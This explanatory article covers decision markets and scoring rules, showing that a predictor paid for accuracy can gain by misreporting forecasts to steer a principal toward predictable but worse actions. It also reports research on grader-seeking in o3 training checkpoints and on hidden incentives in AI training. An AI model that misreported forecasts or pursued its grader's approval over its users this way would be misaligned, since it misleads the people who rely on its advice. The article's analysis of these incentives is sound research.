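# How rewarding a predictor for accuracy can bias decisions toward predictable outcomes

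## Forecasts that choose the action: the setting and its terms

People facing a decision often ask someone else what would happen under each option. A company asks consultants how two investments would turn out, a government asks economists about two policies, and many people now ask AI systems such questions. One way to get careful answers is to reward the forecaster according to how closely the forecast matches the outcome. For ordinary forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather, statisticians have known since the 1950s how to set the reward so that forecasters do best by being honest. But a forecast that guides a decision also influences which events happen, and in 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can then gain by misleading the decision maker. The problem first came up in work on human experts and betting markets,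 and has since come up again for AI systems that make predictions.

### A principal, a predictor and two actions

Suppose a factory owner has a machine that is wearing out. She can overhaul it or patch it. Either way, it will run through the winter (success) or break down (failure), and she wants success. She is the *principal*, the decision maker who asks for forecasts, picks an action and has preferences over outcomes. She knows little about machines, so she consults a *predictor*, which may be a person, a market or an AI system. The predictor believes that an overhaul would succeed with probability 0.75 and a patch with probability 0.05.

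The decision maker asks for an *action-conditional forecast*, which gives, for each action, a probability distribution over the outcomes that would follow if she took it. With two possible outcomes, one probability per action is enough. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) represents such a forecast as a matrix with a row for each action. In its example, a company is choosing between solar energy, with a two-thirds chance of profit, and wind, with a two-fifths chance.

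The principal then needs a *decision rule*, which turns forecasts into an action. The most natural is the *max rule*, which picks the action whose forecast she likes best. If the predictor reports its beliefs, the max rule selects the overhaul. Other decision rules choose partly at random, for instance by taking the best-looking action nine times in ten and another one otherwise.

In the standard model, the predictor tries only to maximize its expected score. It has no other stake in whether the machine runs, and it can influence the outcome only through the principal's choice. Chen and colleagues assume the same of their experts. Real consultants may well prefer the bigger contract, and some forecasts change the outcome they describe once people hear them, but the problem Othman and Sandholm found arises without either complication.

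### Scoring a forecast of a single event

A *scoring rule* is a formula that calculates the predictor's score from its forecast and the outcome that occurred. Scoring rules are easiest to understand for an event that the forecast cannot affect. Suppose the owner has already paid for the overhaul and only wants to know how likely it is to hold. The predictor believes the probability of success is *q* = 0.75 and reports a probability *p*, which may differ from *q*.

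Two rules recur throughout the literature. The *logarithmic rule*, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of ln *p* after a success and ln(1 − *p*) after a failure. The *quadratic rule*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In a convenient form, it gives 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² after a success and 1 − 2*p*² after a failure. Authors use different constants and signs, but this is harmless because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, does not change the best report. For the same reason, it does not matter that logarithmic scores are never positive.

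Under the quadratic rule, an honest report of 0.75 scores 0.875 if the machine runs and −0.125 if it breaks. The predictor believes the machine will run with probability 0.75, so its expected score is 0.625. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise the score to 0.995 if the machine runs but lower it to −0.805 if it breaks, which reduces the expected score to 0.545. The table gives the expected score of several reports when the predictor's actual belief is 0.75.

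| Reported probability | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | −0.612 | 0.580 |
| **0.75 (honest)** | **−0.562** | **0.625** |
| 0.90 | −0.655 | 0.580 |
| 0.95 | −0.787 | 0.545 |

The result does not depend on the choice of 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, reporting *p* instead of *q* lowers the predictor's expected score by exactly 2(*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when *p* = *q*. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive below *q*, zero at *q* and negative above it.

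A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*, which means that if the forecast cannot affect the outcome, only the honest forecast maximizes the expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference on the subject, gives this definition. Many sensible-looking formulas are not strictly proper. Suppose the owner pays the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened, so *p* after a success and 1 − *p* after a failure. If the predictor believes the probability of success is 0.75, its expected payment is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, which is highest when it reports 1 instead of 0.75.

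Honesty in this sense means reporting one's beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. Even a badly informed predictor maximizes its expected score, as judged by its own beliefs, by reporting them truthfully, but its average score will be lower than it expected.

### The honest score

The expected score of an honest forecast depends on how likely the event is. The *honest score*, *G(q)*, is this expected score when the true probability of success is *q*. For the logarithmic rule, *G(q)* = *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and for the quadratic rule, *G(q)* = 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*).

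| True probability of success | *G* under the logarithmic rule | *G* under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | −0.562 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | −0.199 | 0.905 |

An honest forecast of a coin toss earns the least, and the score climbs as the outcome becomes easier to call. Both rules are also symmetric, so *G*(0.05) = *G*(0.95). An almost certain failure is worth as much to the predictor as an almost certain success. (Some strictly proper rules treat the two outcomes differently, and their low point can lie away from 0.5.)

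The curve of *G* is *convex*, which means it bends upward, so that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Gneiting and Raftery give a short proof. For a fixed report *p*, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability *q*, because it is an average of two fixed scores. Each possible report gives one such line. Under a proper rule the honest report has the highest expected score at every *q*, so *G* follows the highest line at each point, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex.

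Conversely, any strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 is the honest score of some strictly proper scoring rule. When the predictor reports *p*, its score is given by the tangent to the curve at *p*: the tangent's height at 1 after a success, and its height at 0 after a failure. This rule is strictly proper because the tangent touches the curve at *p* and lies below it everywhere else. Apart from technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule for two outcomes can be constructed this way. Any rule that makes honesty strictly optimal therefore has a convex honest score, as the two formulas above do.

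This property is useful in ordinary forecasting because it rewards the predictor for gathering information. Suppose an inspection of the overhauled machine would move the predictor's probability from 0.75 to either 0.55 or 0.95, with equal chances. Under the quadratic rule, its honest score would then be either 0.505 or 0.905. The average is 0.705, compared with 0.625 without the inspection, so the predictor has a reason to inspect the machine.

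The same property makes raw scores a poor guide to skill when forecasters face different events. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up skill with the predictability of the events, and note that weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others. A mediocre forecaster can outscore an excellent one who works where the weather is harder to predict. However, a weather forecaster's predictions do not affect which climate they have to forecast.

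### Only one forecast meets its outcome

Before the owner decides, the predictor reports 0.75 for the overhaul and 0.05 for the patch, and she orders the overhaul. In spring she learns whether the overhaul held, but she will never know whether a patch would have held, so she has nothing to compare with the 0.05. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes the forecasts for untaken actions as counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate. If the predictor had reported 0.01 or 0.60 for the patch, she would still have ordered the overhaul, and the predictor's score would have been the same.

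So the principal can apply her scoring rule to only one row of the forecast, and the report determines which row through her decision rule. The proof that honesty is optimal assumed that the event stays the same whatever the predictor says, which is no longer true here.

### Hanson's decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the first design of this kind, which uses a market as the predictor. He posted the idea online in April 1996 and published it in 1999 in an article called "Decision Markets". His 1996 page, *Policy Markets*, uses an election as its example. People bet on whether the United States will go to war, and the organizers refund all the bets if Clinton does not win. In a second market, bets on war stand only if he loses. The difference between the two prices estimates how his election would change the risk of war. Hanson's October 1999 talk, also called *Decision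 Markets*, applies the same comparison to crime with and without gun control, and suggests others, such as a company's stock price if it keeps or dismisses its chief executive.

The factory owner would have two markets, one for each action. A contract in the overhaul market costs *x* and pays $1 if she overhauls the machine and it runs. If she overhauls it and it breaks, the contract pays nothing. If she patches it instead, the organizer voids the market and refunds every trader's *x*. Let *r* be the chance that she chooses the overhaul. A trader who thinks an overhaul would succeed with probability *q* expects a profit of *r*(*q* − *x*) from buying, since a refunded trade makes no profit or loss. As long as *r* is above zero, the trader expects to profit from buying when *x* is below *q* and from selling when *x* is above it. The price should therefore settle near the traders' estimate of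 the chance that an overhaul would succeed, and they don't need to predict whether she will order one.

Without conditional markets, an observer has to infer the effect of a choice from prices that happen to move together. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) gives an example from a Senate race in Maine. A scandal raised the market probability that a Democratic candidate would drop out by 87 percentage points and the probability of a Democratic win by 9. This suggests that his candidacy was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, but only if the scandal affected that chance mainly by making him more likely to withdraw. Conditional markets would have shown his effect directly, even before the scandal.

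Hanson recognized from the start that prices can mislead, even when every trader is honest, if new information comes out after traders set them but before the decision. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. The organizer revealed which kind it was a day before the markets closed, then flipped the coin with the higher price and voided the other market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, and they were right to, because if B proved to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. They therefore had little risk of losing. Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to make the decision immediately after the prices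 form.

The profit calculation above takes *r* as given, but the owner decides by looking at the prices, so a trader who moves a price may also change *r*. Chen and colleagues note that Hanson did not analyze the incentives this creates. Few organizations have tried the scheme, so there has been little practical pressure to settle the question. Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) that trials had begun only in the last few years.

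### Two senses of "incentive"

The word "incentive" has two senses. In the first, it describes a scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives an incentive for honesty because the honest report has the highest expected score, which is a mathematical fact that holds even if the forecasts come from a random number generator. In the second, it describes what a particular forecaster tends to do. An incentive in the first sense usually produces one in the second for a consultant who understands the payment rule and wants the money. It does so much less reliably for an AI system. Training makes outputs like those that scored well more likely, but the result depends on the data, the algorithm and the amount of training as well as on the scoring rule.

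Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, measured part of that gap. They trained five copies of one language model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule. All five rules were strictly proper, so the copies had the same incentive in the first sense, but they behaved differently on 965 new questions. The average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.043 for the copy trained on the logarithmic rule and 0.095 for one trained on a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5. Overall accuracy differed less. The main comparison uses a single training run per rule, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

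The training algorithm can also change which probability a model learns to report, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a common method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of scores within the group. If that spread depends on which outcome occurred, the division gives the outcomes unequal weight. For example, if the true probability of success is 0.75 and scores vary twice as much after failures as after successes, the method pushes the model toward reporting about 0.86. Ye and colleagues left the division out, and found in tests that restoring it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

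A system may also not use a way of scoring higher that its training allows. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls such an unused opportunity a hidden incentive when it involves changing the data the system will later face, and warns that changing the algorithm or training regime can lead the system to start using it.

Good behaviour also doesn't show which disposition produced it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a model pursuing its grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, the researchers led models to believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training, often sided with the grader, and did so more as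 training went on. Similarly, under a strictly proper rule, a predictor disposed to report its beliefs and one disposed to report whatever scores best will give the same forecast of tomorrow's rain, so the factory owner could not tell from a long record of such forecasts which of the two she was consulting about her machine.

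## The 2010 proof that accuracy scores favour predictable actions

When a predictor's report determines which of its forecasts the owner will score, a dishonest report can score higher than an honest one. Othman and Sandholm showed this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), first with a small example and then with proofs for whole classes of scoring rules.

### A profitable lie about the better action

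In Othman and Sandholm's example, a principal chooses between two actions, A and B. The predictor knows that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. The principal wants success and follows the max rule. She then scores the forecast for the action she took with the logarithmic rule 1 + log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred.

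If the predictor is honest, the principal takes A. The predictor gave each outcome a probability of 0.5, so it scores 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether A succeeds or fails. Now suppose it is honest about B but reports only a 0.2 chance that A will succeed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses this figure when it retells the example. The principal then takes B. The predictor scores 0.875 if B fails and 0.398 if B succeeds, and failure is three times as likely, so its expected score is 0.756. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by about 0.06 and halves the principal's chance of success.

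| Report for A (truth 0.5) | Report for B (truth 0.25) | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.699 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | A | 0.699 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.756 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | B | 0.756 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 0.695 |

The lie doesn't lower the predictor's score, because the principal never takes A and so never scores the forecast for it. For the same reason, any report for A below 0.25 works equally well.

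The predictor can also get B chosen by exaggerating B's prospects, as the last row shows. This scores worse than honesty, because the principal will take B and score the exaggerated forecast. A predictor that maximizes its score will therefore understate the good action's prospects and describe the bad action accurately.

This makes steering hard to detect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways an action-conditional forecast can be correct. It is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the principal might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions she then has no chance of taking. Reporting 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B leads her to take B, whose true probability of success is 0.25, so the forecast is observationally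 correct. If she faced a thousand such decisions and checked the forecasts for the actions she took, she would find that about a quarter of those actions had succeeded, as forecast.

### Why no score rewards honesty about every action

Othman and Sandholm prove in Theorem 1 that under the max rule, no scoring rule makes a completely honest report the only best one. This follows immediately if the score depends only on the forecast for the action taken. In the second row of the table, for example, the predictor reports 0.01 for B instead of 0.25 without lowering its score.

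The principal also can't get around this by scoring the whole report, for example by deducting points when the forecasts for rejected actions look implausibly low. To see why, imagine two versions of the factory. In both, an overhaul would succeed with probability 0.75. A patch would succeed with probability 0.05 in the first version and 0.60 in the second. The honest reports are therefore (0.75, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.60).

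Whether the report is (0.75, 0.05) or (0.75, 0.60), the owner orders the overhaul, which succeeds with the same probability in both versions. Neither report's expected score therefore changes between versions. For the honest report to be the only best one in each version, (0.75, 0.05) would have to score higher than (0.75, 0.60) in the first version and lower in the second, which is impossible with unchanged scores.

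The argument does not depend on the formula for the score, but it assumes that the owner always takes the action with the best forecast. It therefore does not apply if the owner sometimes chooses at random.

But the owner may not mind much. If the overhaul is the better action and the predictor is honest about it, she loses nothing from a careless forecast for the patch. Othman and Sandholm therefore consider a weaker standard. A scoring rule and a decision rule are together *quasi-strictly proper* if they strictly reward honesty about the action taken and never reward lying about the others. As Hudson states the definition, the principal must also end up with the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth.

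Some of the reward should be strict, because a fixed fee gives an expert no reason to be accurate, even though it never pays more for a lie. Chen and colleagues make this point with the example of always paying an expert $5.

The weaker standard combines two requirements that Boeken and colleagues prefer to keep separate: the forecast must be correct, and the predictor's score must agree with the principal's interests. An ordinary strictly proper rule meets the first requirement as far as the principal can check it, because whichever action the predictor steers her toward, it scores best by reporting truthfully about that action. The rule can fail the second requirement, because the predictor may score best by steering her toward an action that is worse for her.

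### The honest score would have to rise with the chance of success

Suppose an overhaul would succeed with probability *q*₁ and a patch with a lower probability *q*₂. If the predictor reports both honestly, the owner orders the overhaul, and the predictor's expected score is the honest score *G*(*q*₁). The predictor could instead report *q*₂ for the patch and something lower for the overhaul. The owner would then choose the patch, and the predictor's expected score would be *G*(*q*₂).

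For honesty to do better, *G*(*q*₁) must exceed *G*(*q*₂). Since the owner doesn't know the probabilities in advance, this has to hold for every pair in which *q*₁ is larger. The honest score must therefore keep rising as the probability of success goes from 0 to 1 (Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 5).

For a strictly proper rule, a rising honest score is also enough. Whatever the predictor reports, its expected score is at most the honest score for the action the owner then takes. If the honest score *G* rises with the probability of success, it is highest for the best action. The predictor can reach that maximum only by getting the best action chosen and truthfully reporting its probability of success.

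The familiar scoring rules fail this test because they are symmetric, meaning that swapping the names of the outcomes makes no difference, so *G*(*q*) = *G*(1 − *q*). A curve with the same height at 0.25 and 0.75 can't rise all the way from 0 to 1, so no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule (Theorem 6).

The same reasoning works with more than two outcomes. For any action, we can imagine another that differs only in that two outcomes have swapped probabilities. If the principal likes one of these outcomes better and their probabilities are unequal, she prefers one action to the other. Under a symmetric rule, both actions have the same honest score, so the predictor has no reason to help her get the one she prefers.

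The theorem covers the logarithmic and quadratic rules, and also the spherical rule, another classic that Gneiting and Raftery describe. It does not cover rules that treat success and failure differently, and Othman and Sandholm found one such rule that gives the predictor an incentive to report honestly.

Hudson, writing about AI predictors, argues that a symmetric rule is useful because the principal doesn't have to state her preferences over all the outcomes. Stating them is easy when the outcome is a machine running or breaking down, but much harder for a government comparing two policies or for anyone trying to write down what an AI system should value. With a symmetric rule, the principal can collect the forecasts first and then decide which she prefers. Theorem 6 shows that if she uses such a rule and always chooses the action that looks best, a single predictor has no reliable reason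 to be honest.

### When steering pays

Theorem 6 shows only that a symmetric rule rewards steering in some situations. With two outcomes, these situations are easy to identify. Since *G* is convex and symmetric, the honest score for an action depends only on how far its probability of success is from 0.5, and rises with that distance. The predictor gains by steering if some worse action's probability of success is further from 0.5 than the best action's.

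This condition can be simplified. Let *b* be the probability that the best action succeeds and *w* the probability that a worse one does. Then *w* is further from 0.5 than *b* exactly when (*w* − 0.5)² > (*b* − 0.5)², which rearranges to (*b* − *w*)(1 − *b* − *w*) > 0. Since *b* is greater than *w*, the first factor is positive, so the predictor gains from steering exactly when *b* + *w* < 1. This happens when it assigns a higher probability to the worse action failing than to the best one succeeding.

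The table applies this to several pairs, using the quadratic rule from the previous section.

| Best action | Worse action | Sum | Honest score, best | Honest score, worse | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.520 | 0.580 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.625 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.905 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.820 | 0.905 | Yes |
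| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.680 | 0.580 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.820 | 0.580 | No |

The owner's decision, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.05, gives her predictor an incentive to misreport. Its expected score is 0.625 if it is honest and 0.905 if it reports, say, 0.01 for the overhaul.

Even a 90 percent chance of success doesn't protect her from being steered if the alternative has a 95 percent chance of failing. (A quadratic rule with half the penalties gives honest scores of 0.91 and 0.9525 for that pair, which keeps the same order.) If every available action is more likely than not to succeed, as in the last row, any two probabilities add up to more than 1, so steering doesn't raise the expected score. If even the best action is more likely to fail than to succeed, steering raises the expected score whenever there is a worse action.

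The last column is the same for every symmetric, strictly proper rule, so the owner can't fix the problem by switching from the quadratic rule to the logarithmic one. The choice of rule affects only how much the predictor gains.

With three or more actions, the honest score is highest at one end of the range, because the curve of *G* bends upward. The predictor therefore scores best when the owner takes either the best action or the worst one, never one in between. If the probabilities of success are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, it will steer her to the action with a 0.05 chance.

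So adding a bad option to the list can harm the owner even if she would never knowingly choose it. Suppose she asks about leaving the machine alone, which would certainly end in a breakdown. Predicting that breakdown earns the highest score an honest prediction can get, so the predictor now gains by steering her toward it unless the best action is certain to succeed. She could leave out the terrible options, but she may not know which those are.

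If each action's probability of success were drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, an honest predictor would let the owner succeed two thirds of the time with two actions to choose from, and ten elevenths of the time with ten. A predictor that steers her whenever that raises its expected score would lead her to the action whose probability is furthest from 0.5, which is as likely to be a very bad action as a very good one. She would succeed half the time however many actions she had, no better than if she chose blindly. Real options are not random in this way, and a sensible owner would list mostly promising ones.

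The predictor's gain is also a poor measure of the owner's loss. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor gains 2(*b* − *w*)(1 − *b* − *w*) from steering, while the owner's chance of success falls by *b* − *w*. If the best action succeeds with probability 0.99 and the worst with probability 0.005, the predictor gains less than 0.01, while the owner's chance of success falls by 0.985.

### What "predictable" means

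The most predictable action is the one for which an honest forecast has the highest expected score. With two outcomes, this is the action whose probability of success is furthest from 0.5, but with more outcomes it depends on the scoring rule.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the honest score under the logarithmic rule is the negative of the *Shannon entropy*. Entropy is the average of −ln *q* over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities *q*, and measures how surprising the result will be on average. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all are equally likely. An action is predictable under this rule if its outcomes have low entropy.

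Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports honestly expects a score equal to the sum of the squared probabilities, apart from a constant that some authors subtract. The sum is 1 if one outcome is certain, and 1/*m* if there are *m* equally likely outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an extreme example in which the best action leads to each of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An expert scored on accuracy expects 1/*m* for recommending the first and 1 for recommending the second, so with ten outcomes the bad recommendation scores ten times as much. The expert in this example forecasts only the outcome of the action it recommends, and it can get the higher score without giving any false probabilities. Asking only about the recommended action therefore doesn't solve the problem.

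The two rules can differ on which action is more predictable. Suppose one action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and another leads to three outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The first has the lower entropy (0.69 against 0.82), so the logarithmic rule favours it. The second has the higher sum of squares (0.535 against 0.5), so the quadratic rule favours it. This can't happen when each action has only two possible outcomes.

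Principals often want a number instead of a set of probabilities. The owner might ask for the average profit each action would bring and deduct the squared error from the predictor's pay. The predictor then does best by honestly reporting the mean, and its expected penalty is the variance of the profit. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) defines uncertainty as the average loss that full knowledge would remove. Under this definition, uncertainty is the variance for squared error and the Shannon entropy for the logarithmic rule.

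Scoring a mean is in one respect more dangerous than scoring the probability of success. When there are only two outcomes, an action that is very likely to succeed is also predictable, but an investment with a high average profit can still be hard to predict. Suppose one investment would earn $100,000 on average with a standard deviation of $30,000, and another would earn $60,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000. Neither is likely to lose money, but the expected squared-error penalty is 225 times as high for the better investment. The predictor therefore gains by claiming that the better investment would earn less than $60,000. Squared error also favours small projects over large ones, since shrinking a project to a tenth of its size cuts the variance to a hundredth.

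Predictability depends on the question as well as on the action. The patch looks predictable because the owner asked only whether the machine would last the winter. Suppose she instead asks in which of the winter's twenty weeks, if any, it would break down, and the predictor considers all the weeks equally likely. The honest quadratic score for the patch falls from 0.905 to about 0.05, because the probability of a breakdown is now spread over twenty weeks. The score for the overhaul falls only from 0.625 to about 0.57, because the machine will still most likely run all winter, so the predictor now does better by being honest.

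This works only because it is hard to predict when the bad outcome will happen. If another option would wreck the machine on the first day, the predictor would favour that option under either question. A more detailed question therefore changes which actions the predictor favours, but Theorem 6 still applies to that question.

### Familiar actions are predictable too

So far, the predictor has known the true probability for each action. In practice it may not, and a forecast of 0.5 can have two different causes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, given an X-ray, reports a 50 percent chance that the patient needs a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or it may be a clear case that the model can't read, leaving it unable to distinguish a diagnosis that plainly requires a cast from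 one that plainly doesn't.

Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world, and the second kind *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from the forecaster's ignorance. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. The usual decomposition splits the entropy of the overall forecast into the average entropy that would remain if the forecaster knew the true probabilities, and the rest, which is due to ignorance.

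The expected score for an honest prediction depends only on the total uncertainty about the outcome, whether it comes from missing information or from randomness. A predictor scored on accuracy therefore has the same incentive to avoid an action it has little information about as one whose outcome is truly random.

Suppose the owner can repair her machine with a standard part or a new one. Long experience shows that the standard part lasts the winter 20 percent of the time. The new part would last 98 percent of the time if it suits her machine and 2 percent of the time if it doesn't, and the predictor thinks the two cases equally likely. Its honest forecast that the new part will last is 0.5, so the owner should choose that part. But 0.5 and 0.2 add up to less than 1, so the predictor expects a higher quadratic score from the standard part (0.68 against 0.50).

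Under the logarithmic rule, the entropy of the forecast for the new part is 0.69, and about 0.60 of that comes from not knowing whether the part suits the machine. If the predictor knew, the remaining entropy would be only 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the standard part. So the new part is harder to predict than the standard part for this predictor, but would on average be easier for a better-informed one. The owner can't tell whether the new part is erratic or merely unfamiliar, because the forecast she receives is 0.5 either way.

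Gottwald and Braun prove that more detailed knowledge never raises the lowest achievable expected loss. An action the predictor has studied closely will therefore tend to earn a higher honest score than a similar one it hasn't. Steering can reinforce this preference, because each winter with the standard part, the predictor learns more about that part and nothing about the new one.

Better information doesn't remove the conflict, however. Suppose the predictor learns whether the new part suits the machine. If it does, the chance of success is 0.98 with the new part and 0.2 with the standard one. These add up to more than 1, so the predictor honestly recommends the new part. If it doesn't, the standard part is the better choice at 0.2, but the new part is almost certain to fail, which makes its outcome easier to predict. The predictor therefore scores better by steering the owner toward the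 new part. Over the two cases, her chance of success averages 0.50, the same as with an honest predictor that never learned whether the part was suitable. An honest predictor that had learned this would have given her 0.59.

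## Decision markets and random choice, 2010 to 2014

The results so far concern a single predictor. Othman and Sandholm found in 2010 that having many traders in a market does not by itself remove the problem, even though one might expect a trader who misprices an action to lose money to the next trader who knows better.

### Paying traders for the change they make

In the market they analyze, the organizer posts a probability of success for each action, and traders take turns changing these probabilities instead of trading contracts. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one before it, so a trader who makes the forecast worse has to pay. Hanson designed this scheme for ordinary prediction markets. The organizer's total payment is the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, however many people trade, so the organizer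 doesn't pay twice for the same information.

If the forecast can't affect the event, subtracting the old forecast's score doesn't change the trader's best report, because the expected value of that score is fixed. But if the prices determine the action, her report also determines which of the old forecasts the organizer will score.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, actions A and B would succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.75, but their market prices are 0.8 and 0.2. The principal follows the max rule, and the last trader knows the true probabilities. Suppose the scoring rule gives *p* − *p*²/2 after a success and −*p*²/2 after a failure. Reporting *p* instead of the true probability *q* then lowers the expected score by (*p* − *q*)²/2. An honest report has an expected score of *q*²/2, which rises with the chance of success, so a single predictor would do best by reporting honestly under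 this rule.

If the last trader is honest, she raises B's price from 0.2 to 0.75. A's price is still higher, so the principal chooses A. The trader earns nothing for her large and accurate correction because she did not change A's price.

If she raises B's price to 0.81 instead, the principal takes B. Her trade reduces the error in B's price from 0.55 to 0.06, so her expected profit is (0.55² − 0.06²)/2, or about 0.15. The lie is also safe, because if someone else trades after her and the principal takes A after all, she gets zero, the same as for honesty.

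Now suppose another trader with the same knowledge arrives and finds prices of 0.80 and 0.81.

| What the next trader does | Action taken | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the prices alone | B | 0 |
| Lowers B to its true value, 0.75 | A | 0 |
| Raises A to 0.82 | A | −0.0002 |
| Lowers B to just above 0.80 | B | 0.0005 |

The trader has no financial incentive to correct B's price, because A would then rank above B again, the principal would choose A, and the organizer would pay her nothing for the correction. She can profit only by lowering B's price while keeping it above A's.

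Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, point out that a trader with slightly different beliefs, such as 0.79 for A and 0.74 for B, would have a reason to move these prices. She would trade, but if she is the last to trade, it won't help the principal. She would earn 0.00005 from honest prices but 0.0012 from pricing A at 0.79 and B just above it, and the principal would still take B.

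Chen and Kash also consider paying each trader the full score of her forecast. Under a rule like the one above, this restores the incentive to report honestly, but the organizer's bill grows with the number of traders. They suggest making this offer only occasionally, for instance to one randomly chosen trader per hour or day.

### Profit from correcting a price

The last trader's expected profit is half the difference between the old price's squared error and her own, because the honest score cancels out. She therefore wants the principal to take whichever action the market has mispriced most, rather than the one with the most predictable outcome. In the example this is B, although B's outcome is slightly harder to predict than A's. A single predictor scored with a symmetric rule would not steer the decision here, since 0.8 and 0.75 add up to more than 1.

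The two motives coincide if every price starts at 0.5 and only one person trades. Her profit from an honest correction is (*q* − 0.5)²/2, which is largest for the action whose probability is furthest from 0.5. The scoring rule itself favours likely successes, but subtracting the starting price's score cancels that advantage.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the market problem with their example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If she corrects only solar's price, the company invests in wind, and she earns zero because she has not improved wind's price. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and her expected profit is 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. The company's chance of a profit is then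 one third instead of two fifths.

Here the expert underprices the better action instead of overpricing the worse one. A later trader with the same beliefs could undo this lie by raising wind's price from zero back to two fifths. The company would then invest in wind, and the trader would expect to earn 0.32. So competition punishes some lies, but a trader who overprices the worse action, as in Othman and Sandholm's example, runs little risk.

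Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used a simulation to test whether learning agents would find these strategies. A principal picks one of two urns and wants one of the "red" type. Each agent draws a ball as a clue and reports a probability for each urn, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's reports to raise its score. With a single agent and the max rule, most runs ended in accurate reports, although lying would have scored higher. In other runs, the agent learned to understate the probability for the urn it had no clue about, so that the principal would pick the urn whose price the agent had improved.

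The agents learned this lie only for encouraging clues. After a discouraging clue, an agent has to understate the other urn by a lot to change the principal's choice, and any smaller understatement just lowers its score. An algorithm that improves by small steps therefore has trouble learning to understate by enough. With three agents, the first learned to overstate both urns and took most of the reward, but the later ones corrected its overstatements, and the final prices were about as accurate as in a market with sound incentives. Each agent had only a few adjustable weights, so the results are weak evidence of what a more capable learner would find.

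### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

Chen and colleagues published a remedy in 2011 and developed it further in 2014. It works for a single predictor as well as for a market. The factory owner first collects a forecast for each action. She then assigns every action a positive probability and uses these probabilities to draw one action at random. The probabilities can be as uneven as she likes, such as 99 percent for the action that looks best and 1 percent for the other. After she carries out the chosen action and sees the outcome, she scores the forecast for that action with any strictly proper rule and divides the score by the probability she gave that action.

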